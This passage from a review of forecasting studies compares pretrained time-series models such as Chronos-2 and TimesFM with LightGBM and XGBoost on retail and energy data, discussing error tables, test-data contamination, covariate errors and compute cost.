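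In year-ahead forecasts on the six Dominick's categories and M5, LightGBM beat every pretrained model, as did the average of its forecasts and the world model's. TimesFM with the plan scored 1.813 on M5, far worse than the 1.064 from repeating last year's sales.

### Energy data: the pretrained models catch up or lead

Obermeier and colleagues compared pretrained models with XGBoost and random forests on 54 energy series, such as national demand, wind output, electricity prices and the consumption of single households. The models forecast one to three days ahead, mostly in quarter-hour steps. All the tree models received lags, calendar columns and, where relevant, weather forecasts that would have been available at the time. An automatic procedure selected up to 50 input columns, and a search of 250 trials per quantile set the tree models' settings.

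The table gives the median error for some of the categories. The error is the root mean squared error divided by the average size of the values.

| Data | Chronos-2 with covariates | Chronos-2 without | XGBoost | XGBoost, several outputs per tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All series | 0.472 | 0.573 | 0.611 | 0.644 | 0.696 |
| Wind and solar | 0.347 | 0.562 | 0.508 | 0.596 | 0.603 |
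| National and industrial demand | 0.038 | 0.041 | 0.063 | 0.052 | 0.108 |
| Market prices | 0.308 | 0.331 | 0.462 | 0.465 | 0.456 |
| Household demand | 0.791 | 0.785 | 0.985 | 0.783 | 1.00 |

With covariates, Chronos-2's overall error was 23% lower than XGBoost's. TiRex-2, another pretrained model that accepts covariates, nearly matched Chronos-2 with an error of 0.474. Without covariates, Chronos-2's overall error was only 6% lower than XGBoost's, and its error on wind and solar was higher.

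These trees were weaker than the ones that win contests. Obermeier and colleagues trained a separate model for each series, so the trees lacked the pooling across series that helped every M5 prize-winner. The main XGBoost model forecast recursively over up to 288 steps, and its hyperparameter search used at most the last 5,000 time steps, or about 52 days. On household demand, a version with several outputs per tree had a 21% lower error than the standard version and matched Chronos-2. A direct model trained on many households or wind farms together might have narrowed the gap further, but the study did not include one.

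EnergyBench compared pretrained models with LightGBM in real time. One LightGBM model trained on the same 28 days that the pretrained models received as context, and another trained on two years and gave recent data more weight. The table shows relative errors for models with covariates. Only rows with the same number of days are comparable, because some models joined later.

| Model | Days | All targets | Price | Wind | Solar | Demand |
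|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 3.0 | 31 | 0.282 | 0.229 | 0.160 | 0.336 | 0.686 |
| Chronos-2 | 31 | 0.295 | 0.228 | 0.184 | 0.367 | 0.637 |
| LightGBM, 28 days of data | 31 | 0.337 | 0.300 | 0.154 | 0.396 | 1.026 |
| Timestral | 18 | 0.273 | 0.250 | 0.151 | 0.321 | 0.597 |
| t0-gamma (The Forecasting Company) | 18 | 0.275 | 0.224 | 0.162 | 0.344 | 0.586 |
| LightGBM, two years of data | 18 | 0.293 | 0.262 | 0.143 | 0.381 | 0.685 |

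Five pretrained models that take covariates directly ran for nearly the whole month. Four beat the 28-day LightGBM model, with errors of 0.282 to 0.320 compared with LightGBM's 0.330 to 0.337 on the days each pair shared, and the fifth was level with it. LightGBM was the best of the group on wind, but its demand forecasts were slightly worse than repeating last week's demand, since four weeks of data are too few to learn how demand responds to the weather. Training on two years of data cut its overall error from 0.322 to 0.293 on the days both versions ran. The lower error is within the pretrained models' range of 0.270 to 0.323.

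Genov and colleagues kept both LightGBM models simple and did not tune them, so a specialist could probably do better. The main score, absolute error, also favours most of the pretrained models because they forecast the median, while LightGBM was trained on squared error. On the 18 shared days, the two-year LightGBM model was 7% behind Timestral on absolute error but only 3% behind on squared error.

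On eight series for which electricity grid operators publish forecasts before the auction closes, LightGBM with two years of data and Timestral both had 11% more error than the operators. LightGBM's error was within 1% of the operators' on wind and solar but 22% higher on demand. Timestral's was 16% higher on wind and solar and 6% higher on demand.

Combining the two kinds of model helped again, but only slightly. The median of five pretrained models' forecasts had an error of 0.247, and adding the two-year LightGBM model lowered it to 0.240. Both errors were lower than any single model's over the same 14 days, but two weeks is too short a test to rely on a difference of 0.007. The whole live record covers one autumn month, so it misses summer's solar peaks and winter's peaks in demand.

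### Test data the models may already know

Contest data sets are public, and developers of pretrained models collect public series, so a model may have trained on a test series and memorised some of the answers. Auer and colleagues found that 55% of their test data overlapped with the training data of an earlier Moirai model, and 18% with that of TTM, a small model from IBM. Genov and colleagues point to a subtler overlap, in which the model has trained on a related series from the same period. For example, a network trained on French wind output for a given week has an unfair advantage in forecasting Belgian wind output for that week.

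Obermeier and colleagues found none of their 54 series in the published lists of pretraining data. They also repeated the comparison on the data sets least likely to have leaked. Chronos-2's lead shrank only a little, with a score of 0.38 against 0.46 for XGBoost. The models may still have been trained on some of these series if developers did not disclose all their training data. EnergyBench avoids this problem because the models forecast the next day's wind output before anyone knows it.

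Iyer and Dabbeeru don't report checking whether their retail data overlaps with the models' pretraining data. M5 has been public since 2020, so some of its series may have been in the pretraining data of TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt or Timestral. Any overlap would have helped the pretrained models, yet they lost to LightGBM on M5 by a wide margin, so contamination can't explain the trees' lead in retail. It could, however, make the lead look smaller than it is.

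### What tips the balance

The amount of training history matters most in the energy comparisons. Obermeier and colleagues found that the accuracy of Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 stopped improving once the context reached about 2,000 steps, or three weeks of 15-minute data. LightGBM needed far more than four weeks of data on EnergyBench. A pretrained model therefore suits a new wind farm with a month of records.

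A short training history reduced accuracy less in retail. Iyer and Dabbeeru retrained LightGBM on a single year of data for eight of their data sets. On seven of them, it was still more accurate than TimesFM with the plan, even though TimesFM could look back up to 512 days or weeks. A year of sales for thousands of products gives the trees many examples of each weekday and price cut, while a single wind series gives them only one example of each day's weather.

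Trees that use product labels are weak at forecasting new products. When Iyer and Dabbeeru kept some products out of training, the world model's error rose by at most 0.040, while LightGBM's rose by up to 0.311 with labels and up to 0.061 without them. The world model was clearly more accurate than the label-free LightGBM on four of the five data sets tested. It also beat LightGBM on series with fewer than 26 weeks of sales in six of nine data sets.

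Pretrained models treat every series as new, so they should lose nothing in this situation, but Iyer and Dabbeeru did not test them. They also did not have any model forecast a product on its first day.

Inaccurate future covariates can make forecasts worse than having none. Kaljevic and colleagues forecast electricity demand for three power systems with Chronos-2, fine-tuned on each system's data, and added random errors to the future covariates. For California, the average error was 2.55% without future covariates and 2.13% with perfect ones. It rose to 2.60% when the added errors were as large as those of a simple statistical forecast of the covariates, and to 3.75% when they were five times as large. At that level, the average error for New England was 7.29%, compared with 3.23% without covariates. The past covariates in these tests were accurate, so the context contained no sign that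 the future ones would be unreliable.

Trees trained on actual weather also can't learn how much to trust weather forecasts. EnergyBench avoids this problem by building the 28-day history from the forecasts that were available on each past morning.

Pretrained models take less time and effort to use than boosted trees. In an early round of Iyer and Dabbeeru's experiments, a LightGBM run on M5 typically took 78 minutes on a processor, while a TimesFM run took four minutes on a graphics card. Their later search for settings took 4,305 hours of computing for LightGBM and the world model together, but a forecaster could skip most of it because the gains largely vanished on later data. EnergyBench runs all of its more than 40 entries on a four-core server in 17 minutes. Pretrained models save more in people's time than in computing time, because nobody has to build lag columns or check them for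 target leakage, though somebody still has to choose and prepare the covariates.

Training a pretrained model further on the user's own data brings back some of that effort, with mixed results. It lowered Chronos-2's error in all of Kaljevic and colleagues' tests without future covariates, which used about three and a half years of hourly training data. In Obermeier and colleagues' study, which trained on one series at a time, it raised Chronos-2's median error from 0.472 to 0.599. Chronos-2's developers recommend further training only for collections of about a hundred series or more.
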